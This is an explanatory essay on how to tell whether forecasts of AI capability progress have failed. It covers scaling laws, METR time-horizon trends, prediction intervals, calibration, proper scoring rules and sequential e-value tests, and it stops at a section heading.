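# How to decide whether a forecast of AI progress has failed

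## What forecasts of AI progress commit themselves to

Forecasts of AI progress are claims about how capable AI systems will be at a later date or after a larger training run. Researchers make them by extrapolating formulas fitted to past training runs, extending a series of test scores, simulating the development of AI, or asking people for their judgement. The outcome seldom matches the forecast exactly, and whether the mismatch is a failure depends first on what the forecaster claimed.

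A dispute from November 2026 concerned the difference between forecasting benchmark results and forecasting real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of public models by METR, a group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, and reached the conclusion in its title. The writer Ramez Naam replied in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that trend charts like METR's badly mislead about real work, though he allowed that they may be "narrowly correct" about a benchmark. Both sides could be right, because a trend can continue exactly as a chart's makers expected and still mislead readers who took the chart for a forecast of office work.

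### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss or score from training compute, parameters or data. For the loss of a language model, a common form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A and B set the size of the penalties for limited parameters and limited data, A/N^a and B/D^b, and the exponents a and b set how fast those penalties shrink as N and D grow. For instance, if a is one third, a model with eight times the parameters has half the penalty A/N^a, because the cube root of eight is two. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from smaller training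 runs, then put in the N and D of a run that nobody has made yet to predict its loss.

The scaling law predicts that if someone trains a model of this kind with N parameters on D tokens of similar text, the loss will be L. The formula contains no date. It gives a single value for the loss, and researchers can give an interval only if they also estimate the uncertainty in its five constants. The prediction is tested by measuring the loss of such a run. A year in which no company trains a larger model is not evidence for or against the law, and neither is a new model that disappoints its users.

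To predict a benchmark score in 2028 from this formula, a forecaster must also estimate how loss translates into score and how compute will grow over time. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D. Either estimate can be wrong even if the formula holds, and critics who announce the end of scaling because of a weak AI product have usually not checked whether the formula or one of these estimates failed.

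### Trends in time

A trend forecast extends a series of past scores into the future. The best-known series is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A note on the method's limits by one of its main authors, published by METR (2026), warns against reading the time horizon as the length of time an AI can work independently, because the AI may need far less or far more time than the human.

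METR begins by timing people on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Models then try the same tasks. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, sets out the two steps that follow. The first fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(k × (ln H − ln t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, k is the steepness of the curve, and H is the model's horizon. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so a model succeeds half the time on tasks of length H. If H = 60 minutes and k = 1, the curve gives 80% success on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. The model's horizon is then 60 minutes at 50% success but 15 minutes at 80%. A horizon forecast is therefore vague unless it includes the success rate.

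The second step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the models' release dates. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double. For example, the METR note puts growth at about sixfold in nine months, which works out to one doubling every three and a half months.

METR plots these horizons on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so a straight line means exponential growth. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of three models: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4, and 40 minutes for o1. The eightfold increase from 30 seconds to 4 minutes takes up as much height on the chart as an increase from 40 minutes to 5 hours and 20 minutes.

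Without an error range, a trend forecast gives a single value for each date, such as a horizon of a certain number of hours by a certain month. It also commits the forecaster to a functional form, the family of curves assumed in the fit, and the form can matter more than the data. The reanalysis fitted four shapes to METR's results and found that they describe the past about equally well. With a straight line, the 50% horizon reaches one month of human work in September 2028 on average, with a 95% range from March 2028 to May 2029. With a quadratic curve, which lets growth speed up, the average is November 2027 and the range is March 2027 to October 2028. A model with a one-month horizon in December 2027 would fall outside the straight line's range but within the quadratic's. Measurements made before then might not show which curve is the better forecast.

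A forecast of a trend's slope is also a different claim from a forecast of its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error would therefore affect a forecast of "a doubling every four months" much less than a forecast of "twenty hours by December", even if both were based on the same chart.

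The next score on the same scale settles a trend forecast, but existing scores can be revised. In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the series. The values changed, though most stayed within the old error ranges, so a forecast should name the version it refers to. There may also be no next score, since METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip certain releases.

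### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The time horizon is based on one suite of tasks, mostly in software. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks to estimate a single score for each model. A plain average would be misleading because developers stop running old tests on new models, and scoring 60% on a hard test shows more capability than scoring 60% on an easy one.

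The remedy is a method from the statistics of school examinations, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes for a related index of mathematical ability. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is σ(g × (θ − δ)), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and g is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values of θ, δ and g that best reproduce the recorded answers. The ECI applies the same method to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Two models that have no test in common can then receive comparable scores if other models have taken the tests of both.

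The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI put the mathematics index on the ECI's scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166, 16 points above GPT-5. That score bears on an ECI forecast, but not directly on a forecast in hours. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, but the rule is an extrapolation from the models METR has measured, so a forecaster who uses it to convert points into hours is also assuming that the rule holds.

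### Models and scenarios

The third kind of forecast describes how AI development works and derives the consequences. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a scenario that describes one path through the coming years, with dated milestones. A scenario gives a single date for each milestone and no probability. The forecasters may think the path is more likely than any other equally detailed one and still expect events to depart from it at some point. A missed milestone therefore shows that events have departed from the path, and by how much, but readers have to look elsewhere for what the forecasters actually believe.

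The same group's AI Futures Model is a simulation that draws uncertain quantities at random and computes a path from each draw. Together, the paths give a full probability distribution over dates and speeds, which a scenario alone does not provide. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) could therefore report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive version had given less than 4% probability to a speed-up of AI progress that they now inferred from METR's work.

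Their forecasts are also conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments did slow development, we could learn little about the model from a late arrival. Arrival is also hard to identify. The milestone they watch most closely, the "superhuman AI researcher", is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. We can't measure that directly, so we will have to test the forecasts mostly against intermediate quantities, such as how much faster research is going.

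### Elicited forecasts

An elicited forecast consists of people's stated judgements. Surveys ask many experts the same question, and the experts may give a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability. Forecasting platforms post a question with written rules for resolving it, collect predictions until a closing date and pool them, often by taking the median. The result can be a point (the median year), an interval, or a full distribution if the organisers ask for enough points on it. The question's rules determine which observation settles it, and a survey question may be worded too loosely for any observation to do so.

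If five experts name 2028, 2030, 2032, 2036 and 2050 as their median years for some event, the range from 2028 to 2050 measures how much they disagree. None of them has given a probability that the event will happen within that range, and each may think it could happen well outside it.

A single person's forecast can be more explicit than a survey. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. She raised that to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 20th percentile at about 15 hours and her 80th at about 40. Her judgement therefore included a trend forecast, as is common.

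By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra declared her forecast much too conservative. The measurement did not contradict her forecast, because it was still below her range and the deadline was ten months away. But she now expected a higher figure by the end of the year than she had before.

### The trend line and the next model

Cotra's numbers and METR's measurement come with different types of ranges. People use the four terms below when they compare a forecast with an outcome.

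| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | A range for an estimated quantity, such as a slope or a mean, given the data | METR's 95% interval for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6: 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Prediction interval | A range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability | Cotra's range for the end of 2026: 15 to 40 hours, with 60% probability |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur | Of 50 events that a forecaster puts at 80%, about 40 happen |
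| Sharpness | How narrow a forecast's distribution is | 15 to 40 hours at 60% is sharper than 5 to 100 hours at 60% |

Mixing up the first two leads to premature verdicts. Suppose that developers released twenty models, one a month, and that a straight line runs through the logarithms of their horizons. The models scatter around the line by about half a doubling, a factor of 1.4 up or down. Extended by one month, the line passes through 8 hours. The two 95% intervals around that point, counted in doublings, are

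confidence interval: ± 2.1 × s × √(1/n + d²/S)

prediction interval: ± 2.1 × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

The scatter s is 0.5, and the number of past models n is 20. The forecast date is d = 10.5 months from the middle of the data, and the squared distances of the past release dates from that middle add up to S = 665. A multiplier of 2.1 gives 95% intervals with this many points. The confidence interval is ± 0.49 doublings, or 5.7 to 11.2 hours, and the prediction interval is ± 1.16 doublings, or 3.6 to 17.9 hours. The prediction interval is wider only because its formula has an extra 1 under the square root, which accounts for the new model's own scatter.

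Suppose the twenty-first model has a horizon of 5 hours, which falls below the shaded band around the fitted line. That band is often the confidence interval, which shows where the line may lie, and past models were scattered more widely than that. One point below the band is therefore not enough to show that progress has slowed. Even if the old trend continues unchanged, about 39% of new models will land outside this confidence interval, compared with 5% outside the prediction interval. Having more data makes a false alarm more likely, because with hundreds of past models the confidence interval narrows toward the line, while the prediction interval stays at about a factor of two in each direction.

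The error works in the other direction too. The reanalysis of METR's data, whose main fit ended with GPT-5.2, estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later. At the estimated rates, five hours would grow to between 7.0 and 8.0 hours in that time. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but this does not establish a break with the trend, because the range of 7.0 to 8.0 reflects only uncertainty about the slope. It leaves out the scatter of individual models around the trend and measurement error, and METR's own interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, contains the whole range. Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

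## When a forecast stated in probabilities counts as wrong

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that some AI system will reach a time horizon of 100 hours by December, and one does in November. Critics say the forecast was wrong. The forecaster replies that events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and this was one of those times. The outcome doesn't contradict this reply, but the forecaster could have defended a one-in-a-million forecast the same way.

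### Why no outcome contradicts a probability

An observation refutes a claim only if the claim rules that observation out. A forecast that gives every possible outcome some probability, however small, rules out none of them, so no observation can refute it. Forecasters could avoid this by giving some outcomes a probability of zero, but statisticians advise against it because no amount of evidence can then raise that probability.

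The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, and he saw that probabilistic theories threatened this view because no run of outcomes strictly contradicts them. If a supposedly fair coin comes up heads every time, everyone will stop believing that it is fair, yet a fair coin must produce long runs of heads now and then. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, since several long runs are only parts of one longer and rarer sequence, which a fair coin can also produce. Popper's answer was a rule of method. Scientists decide to treat very improbable outcomes as if the theory had prohibited them, and they give up the theory in practice when one occurs. Someone still has to choose how improbable an outcome must be for the rule to apply.

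The idea predates Popper and is known as Cournot's principle, after the French mathematician Antoine Cournot. It holds that an event with a very small probability will, for practical purposes, not happen. According to *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016), Cournot seems to have been the first to suggest that only this principle connects mathematical probabilities with the world.

An obvious objection is that improbable things happen all the time. If we toss a fair coin 20 times, each exact sequence of heads and tails has a probability of about one in a million, yet one of them is bound to occur. Similarly, any sensible forecast of AI progress gave a tiny probability to the exact combination of date, developer and score for the next record.

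A critic must name the improbable event beforehand, rather than search a finished chart for its oddest feature. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) includes this condition in its definition of Cournot's principle, which applies to an improbable event "singled out in advance". *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) recounts the mathematician Maurice Fréchet's distinction between two forms of the principle. Under the strong form, the chosen event will not happen on a single trial, while under the weak form it will happen only very rarely over many trials. Critics need the strong form to reject a forecast because of one outcome, but the weak form is enough for judging a forecaster's record.

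It also matters whether another explanation makes the event less surprising. Twenty heads in a row are about 127,000 times as probable with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time as with a fair one. Any particular sequence of ten heads and ten tails is just as improbable as twenty heads if the coin is fair, but its probability with the biased coin is only about one in 29 billion, so it gives no reason to reject the fair coin.

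The statistician Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, sets a stricter standard for falsification than Popper. He counts a probabilistic theory as falsified only if it gives probability 1 to an event specified in advance and the event does not happen. By this standard, no outcome can falsify a single statement such as "a 30% chance by 2028". A long series of such statements can fail, because it commits the forecaster to predicting that, in the long run, the average stated probability will match the share of events that happen. Dawid admits that a definitive test of this kind typically requires infinitely many observations.

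Judging a probabilistic forecast from finitely many observations always carries some risk of error. Suppose critics name in advance a set of outcomes that has a 5% probability under the forecast, and reject the forecast if the result falls in that set. They will wrongly reject about one sound forecast in twenty. A probabilistic forecast can be refuted only in this sense, so a critic who calls one refuted should be able to state the error rate.

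### Five meanings of "the forecast failed"

A hypothetical forecast made in January gives a median of 24 hours and an 80% interval of 12 to 48 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR will have measured by December. In December the figure is 60 hours. Critics who call the forecast a failure could mean any of five things.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The central estimate missed | One outcome |
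| The interval missed | One outcome, and an interval with a probability stated beforehand |
| The stated probabilities are miscalibrated | Many outcomes of separate forecasts by the same person or method |
| A rival forecast did better | The rival's probabilities for the same questions, stated beforehand, and an agreed way of scoring them |
| The underlying law no longer holds | Several results that depart from the law, with its inputs as assumed and the measurements sound |

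The central estimate and the interval both missed the outcome of 60 hours, but neither miss is remarkable. An outcome almost never lands exactly on the median, so the size of a miss should be judged against the spread that the forecaster allowed for. If the forecaster's distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave a probability of about 4.5% to 60 hours or more, and about 9% to a surprise at least this large in either direction. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals miss one time in five, and their 60% intervals, the kind Cotra gave for the end of 2026, miss two times in five.

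A forecast can fail even if the scaling law behind it holds, because the forecaster may have misjudged how fast compute would grow. The law can also break down while the outcome stays inside a wide forecast interval. The law therefore needs its own test, based on the compute developers actually used and on more than one model, because any single result may differ from the trend by chance.

### Counting misses

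To find out whether someone's 80% intervals deserve the label, we can count how often they miss. Suppose the forecaster has answered ten independent questions. If the intervals are sound, the probability of exactly k misses is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(10−k)

Suppose a forecast gives each of ten independent events an 80% chance of happening. If those probabilities are right, the most likely result is two misses, with a probability of 30%. The chance of three or more misses is 32%, of four or more 12%, and of five or more about 3%. A critic who accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the forecast therefore needs at least five misses in ten to call it wrong.

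Fewer than five misses don't show that the forecaster is well calibrated, though. If the intervals really contain the outcome only 60% of the time, which is serious overconfidence, the chance of five or more misses in ten is just 37%, so the test will usually fail to detect the problem. With forty questions, the critic can set the threshold at 13 misses. A well-calibrated forecaster has about a 4% chance of 13 or more misses, while the overconfident one has an 87% chance. Ten questions also can't show that intervals are too wide, because even a well-calibrated forecaster has an 11% chance of no misses.

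These figures assume that the questions are independent, which questions about AI often aren't. If all ten answers depend on when one company releases its next model, a single delay could make all ten intervals miss. If the intervals always miss together or not at all, the chance of ten misses is 20%, compared with one in ten million for independent questions.

Counting misses also ignores where the outcomes landed. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe the usual remedy, which is to note the percentile of the forecaster's distribution at which each outcome fell. For the 60-hour result above, that is about the 95th percentile. If the forecaster is calibrated, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many questions. They pile up at one end if the forecaster is biased, at both ends if the distributions are too narrow, and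 in the middle if they are too wide. (For an ensemble, the outcome's rank among the members does the same job.)

Opposite errors can cancel in such a count. Arnold and colleagues imagine a weather forecaster whose predictions err in one direction for half the year and in the opposite direction for the other half, so that the forecasts look accurate over the full year. Dawid gives a starker case, in which the forecast is always 50% and the outcomes strictly alternate between 1 and 0. The overall frequency matches the forecast perfectly, but every round that follows a 1 is a 0. Testing only those rounds is fair because the forecaster could have identified each one before it took place. A critic could likewise check an AI forecaster's questions on software and on robotics separately, provided the split doesn't depend on the answers.

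### Comparing a forecast with a rival

A badly calibrated forecaster can still be the best one available. We can only find out by comparing them with another forecaster. Suppose the first gave a probability of 0.1 to each of three independent events, a rival gave 0.4 to each, and all three happened. The likelihood ratio is the probability the rival gave to what happened, divided by the probability the first forecaster gave to it. It is 0.4/0.1 = 4 after one event, 16 after two and 64 after three.

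The rival also thought this result was unlikely, and gave the three events together a probability of only 6.4%. The result favors the rival because that is 64 times the forecaster's 0.1%. How likely the rival is to be right also depends on how plausible the rival's view was to begin with, so a ratio of 64 doesn't make the rival 64 times as likely to be right. If we had thought the odds were 100 to 1 against the rival, they would now be 100 to 64 against.

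We also have to include the events that did not happen. The forecaster gave each of those outcomes a probability of 0.9 and the rival gave it 0.6, so each one reduces the likelihood ratio by a third. If there had been nine questions and three of the events happened, the ratio would be 64 × (2/3)^6, or about 5.6. If there had been ten questions and one event happened, as the forecaster's 10% would suggest, the ratio would be about 0.1, which favors the forecaster about tenfold.

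A scoring rule extends the comparison to any number of questions by scoring each probability against its outcome. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The rule is proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who says 30% has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 10% or 50% has an expected score of 0.25. Scoring by the absolute difference between p and y is not proper. Under that rule, a forecaster who says 30% has an expected score of 0.42 and could lower it to 0.30 by saying 0%.

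Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, so the example above already used this rule. For a quantity such as a horizon in hours, the continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold ("will it be at most 10 hours?", "at most 11?"). Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, warn that proper rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, so it is best to choose the rule before the outcomes are known.

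Scores are mostly luck when there are few questions. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) lists the probabilities that several forecasters gave the Washington Nationals of winning each of their seven games in baseball's 2019 World Series. The forecasters include the website FiveThirtyEight, a set of Las Vegas betting odds and an imaginary fan who always makes the Nationals the favourites. From these probabilities, the average Brier score, where lower is better, works out at 0.302 for FiveThirtyEight, 0.295 for the betting odds and 0.274 for the fan. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.250, better than all three. Seven games are too few to show that the fan understands baseball better than the bookmakers, yet people draw similar conclusions about people who forecast AI progress from even fewer outcomes.

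The Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, checks whether a difference in scores is larger than luck would explain. In its simplest form the statistic is

t = √n × D / s

D is the average difference between the two forecasters' scores, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of questions. Values of t beyond about ±2 are significant at the 5% level. With D = 0.04 and s = 0.15, for example, 25 questions give t = 1.3, and reaching significance would take about 55. The test relies on a large-sample approximation and, as Choe and Ramdas point out, assumes that the outcomes' statistical behaviour stays the same over time. AI forecasts are few and the field keeps changing, so they fit neither condition well.

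### Checking after every model release

Developers release new models every few weeks, and after each release someone checks the forecasts again. These repeated checks make it more likely that a sound forecast will be judged wrong. A 5% error rate applies when the critic fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. Each further test adds another chance of a significant result through bad luck, and a critic who stops at the first one misses later results that might have reversed it.

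Henzi and Ziegel measured the effect of repeated looks by simulating two forecasters who were equally good by the Brier score. They ran a standard t-test after 150, 300, 450 and 600 forecasts. In 12% of simulations, at least one of the tests showed a significant difference, although the nominal error rate was 5%. The error rate of common tests can reach 15% if people stop when they like the result. A larger sample doesn't prevent this, because the error rate rises with the number of looks, and a false alarm would be certain if someone kept looking forever.

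One kind of test stays valid however often the data are checked, and it is easiest to understand as a bet. A sceptic starts with one dollar and bets against the forecaster at the odds implied by the forecaster's probabilities, never staking more than she has. If those probabilities are right, the bets are fair and her expected wealth stays at one dollar. If her wealth grows large, that is evidence against the probabilities. Her wealth is an example of an e-value, which is a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

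The likelihood ratio from the earlier example is an e-value for the hypothesis that the forecaster's 10% is right. It is multiplied by 4 when an event happens and by 2/3 when one doesn't. If the true chance is 10%, the expected factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair.

A result known as Ville's inequality, after the mathematician Jean Ville, limits how often such a bet can succeed by luck:

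P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For an error rate of α = 5%, the threshold is 20. Suppose the sceptic stops betting as soon as she has 20 dollars. Her expected wealth is still at most one dollar, so her chance of reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, since any greater chance would by itself be worth more than a dollar. The inequality covers the whole history of the bet, so checking after every release doesn't raise the error rate above 5%.

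Suppose there is one question for each of five successive releases, and the events happen at the first, third and fifth. The sceptic's wealth goes from 1 to 4, then 2.7, 10.7, 7.1 and 28.4. After the fifth release she can reject the 10% forecast with an error rate of at most 5%, even if she didn't decide in advance when to stop. If all the events had happened, she could have rejected it after the third release.

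She would have shown that 10% was too low, but not yet that the rival was better. A forecast of 0.4 beats one of 0.1 on the Brier score only if the true chance is above 0.25, the midpoint between them, so the sceptic has to bet against 0.25 to show that the rival is better. Under Henzi and Ziegel's formula, a bet based on the rival's 0.4 is multiplied by only 1.6 each time the event happens and by 0.8 each time it doesn't. Three events in a row bring her to about 4 dollars, and she needs seven in a row to pass 20. It can therefore take far fewer outcomes to reject a forecaster's probabilities than to show that a rival's are better.

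Researchers have built e-values for several of the verdicts above. Arnold and colleagues test whether outcomes fall evenly across the forecast's percentiles, which lets them monitor calibration as results arrive. Henzi and Ziegel test whether one forecaster is at least as good as another at every point in time. Choe and Ramdas object that we would rarely believe this of two unrelated forecasters, so we learn little by rejecting it. They instead test which forecaster is better on average. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends such comparisons to a group of forecasters, with case studies on Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts.

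E-values let an analyst look at the results at any time, but this freedom reduces their power. Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that e-values miss a real difference more often than a test with a fixed sample size does. The loss may be tolerable, since their e-values and the classical tests led to largely the same conclusions about rain forecasts at four European airports. It grows when forecasts are made several steps ahead, because new predictions are due before the old ones have resolved, so the analyst can't simply multiply the results together.

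How much data a comparison needs depends mostly on how far apart the forecasters are. Choe and Ramdas compared FiveThirtyEight with the Las Vegas odds on 25,165 baseball games, and their method showed the bookmakers clearly ahead only after about 10,000 games. No one forecasting AI progress will have a record that long. We can hope to tell which of two forecasters is better when their probabilities differ as much as 0.1 and 0.4, but with 0.30 and 0.35 we probably won't be able to while the questions still matter.

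### Surprising events and vague forecasts

People tend to look up old forecasts after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that this habit can make a terrible forecaster look better than a perfect one. The paper simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part exactly. The "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5, or 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. Across all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the perfect forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist.

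The extremist wins when only the highest outcomes are scored because those outcomes mostly contain a lot of unpredictable upward noise, which a constant exaggeration happens to offset. The effect disappears if most of the variation is predictable. Forecasts of AI releases are at risk because the scores scatter widely around any trend. Someone who predicts a leap every quarter looks prescient after a model doubles the previous record, as does someone who always predicts a plateau after a flat release. Their other predictions aren't counted, just as the events that didn't happen wouldn't have been if we had stopped at a likelihood ratio of 64.

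Lerch and colleagues point out that selecting cases by forecast causes no such problem. Critics can fairly examine every occasion on which someone gave a leap more than a 50% chance, but they shouldn't select the occasions on which a leap occurred. Critics who care mainly about extreme outcomes can use a weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score, which counts only the thresholds above some high value but includes every occasion, so it still penalizes false alarms. With this score, the perfect forecaster's penalty in the simulation was 0.018 and the extremist's was 0.575.

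A forecaster can also avoid failure by giving a very wide range. An 80% interval of 2027 to 2100 for the arrival of human-level AI will not be shown wrong soon. A calibration test offers limited protection against this, because a forecaster could give absurdly wide intervals on eight questions out of ten and absurdly narrow ones on the other two, and 80% of the intervals would still contain the outcome. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting is known for the principle that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Under this principle, a needlessly wide interval is worse than a narrower one that is also calibrated, while an interval that is too narrow fails on calibration.

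The same simulation included a forecaster whose forecasts were needlessly wide. This forecaster knew nothing about the individual cases and gave the overall distribution of outcomes every time. Such a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so no calibration test, however long, would reveal a fault. The average logarithmic score was 1.42, worse than the 1.22 of the forecaster who knew the predictable part. A difference of 0.2 multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 1.2 per question, so a sceptic betting on the sharper forecaster would typically need around fifteen questions to turn one dollar into twenty.

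A vague forecast can be tested only if it includes a distribution, or at least an interval with a probability. A prediction that AI progress "will slow in the coming years" includes neither, so no outcome can count against it until the forecaster says how much it will slow, by when and with what probability.

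## How uncertain an extrapolated scaling law is

A scaling law predicts a single value for the loss of a larger training run, and the measured loss will almost certainly differ from it. To judge the difference, we need to know how far the measured loss could be from the forecast if the law were true. A textbook formula gives part of that range, and the rest comes from the formula's assumptions, such as the shape of the curve and the fitting method.

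### The band around a straight line

Suppose we know E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The loss above E then follows a power law in compute, which is a straight line on logarithmic scales. The variance of a forecast from that line is

s² × [1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx]

This is the earlier formula for the prediction interval of a trend in time, with the logarithm of compute in place of the date. As before, s is the scatter and n is the number of runs. x* is the log compute of the planned run, x̄ is the mean log compute of the existing runs, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that mean. Scaling-law forecasts often reach much further beyond the data than trend forecasts do.

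Suppose a developer trains five models with 10^18, 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP), and wants to forecast a run about 300 times as large as the biggest. The base-10 logarithms of the five runs are 18 to 22, so x̄ = 20 and Sxx = 10, and the target is at about 24.5. The terms in the brackets are 1 + 0.2 + 2.0 = 3.2, so the standard error is 1.8s, compared with 1.1s at the centre of the data.

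The 95% band extends more than two standard errors on each side because five runs give a poor estimate of s. Fitting a line means estimating a slope and a level, which leaves three degrees of freedom. The multiplier on the standard error is therefore 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96, and the band is about ±5.7s.

Suppose E is 1.7, the forecast loss is 2.0, and the scatter of the runs around the line, s, is 2% of the loss above E. The 95% band runs from 1.97 to 2.04. Someone who drew a band of ±2s, from 1.99 to 2.01, would conclude that a run with a loss of 2.03 had broken the law, even though it falls within the 95% band.

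Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show how errors in the small runs reach the forecast. The forecast is a weighted sum of the measured losses (in logarithms), and run j has the weight

h = 1/n + (x* − x̄)(x_j − x̄)/Sxx

In the example, the weights are −0.70, −0.25, 0.20, 0.65 and 1.10, from the smallest run to the largest. An error of 1% in the largest run therefore moves the forecast by 1.1%, while the same error in the middle run moves it by 0.2%. The squares of the weights add up to 2.2, and the new run's own scatter adds 1, which gives the 3.2 above.

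The negative weights matter because small models can easily end up with losses that are too high. Before training, developers choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and a poor choice raises the loss. Lourie and colleagues tried many random settings at each model size. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of them came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries only a few settings will therefore tend to overstate the losses of the smallest models, which makes the fitted line too steep. If the smallest run in the example is 5% too high, the forecast is about 3.5% too low, and a good large run will seem to fall short of it. The variance formula doesn't account for this error because it assumes errors that average zero.

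More data narrows the band, but the largest run the developer can afford isn't always the best way to narrow it. A sixth run at 10^23 FLOP would take nine times as much compute as the first five together and would bring the band to ±4.0s. Repeating all five runs with different random seeds would take only as much compute as the first five did and would bring it to ±3.3s. Repeats also show how much of the scatter is due to chance. To find out whether the curve bends beyond the largest run, though, the developer has to do a larger one.

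### Small errors in loss and large errors in compute

Whether a miss is large depends on its units. If a developer divides compute in the best way between parameters and data, the loss above E falls as compute to the power −ab/(a + b), where a and b are the law's exponents for parameters and data. With a and b both at 0.3, the combined exponent c is 0.15. When a run comes in above its forecast, we can ask how much less compute the law would have needed to reach the same loss:

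compute ratio = [(observed loss − E) / (forecast loss − E)]^(1/c)

With E at 1.7 as before, the ratios are as follows.

| Observed loss above forecast by | Ratio if the forecast was 2.0 | Ratio if the forecast was 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2.7% | 3.0 | 14 |

A small error in loss becomes a large error in compute for two reasons. First, only the part of the loss above E responds to compute, and an error of 1% of the total loss is a much larger share of that part. Second, the exponent 1/c is nearly 7, which turns a modest ratio of losses into a large ratio of compute. The same percentage error in loss produces a larger error in compute as models approach the floor E, as the last column shows.

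Critics can therefore say that a run wasted a third of its compute while defenders say that the law was 1% off, and both are right. Anyone who wants to say later that a law failed should set a tolerance before the run, in the units that matter for their decision. An engineer checking whether a training run has gone wrong may care about loss. Someone using the law to estimate when a capability will arrive needs a tolerance in compute, because they will convert compute into years.

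A result can fall outside a developer's tolerance and still be within the prediction band. In the example with five runs, the band of 1.97 to 2.04 corresponds to a factor of about two in compute either way. If the developer can accept an error of only 20% in compute, a run at 2.03 makes the forecast too inaccurate to use, but it gives no reason to reject the law. The developer could have seen before the run that a forecast with a band this wide was unlikely to be accurate enough.

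### Many curves that fit about equally well

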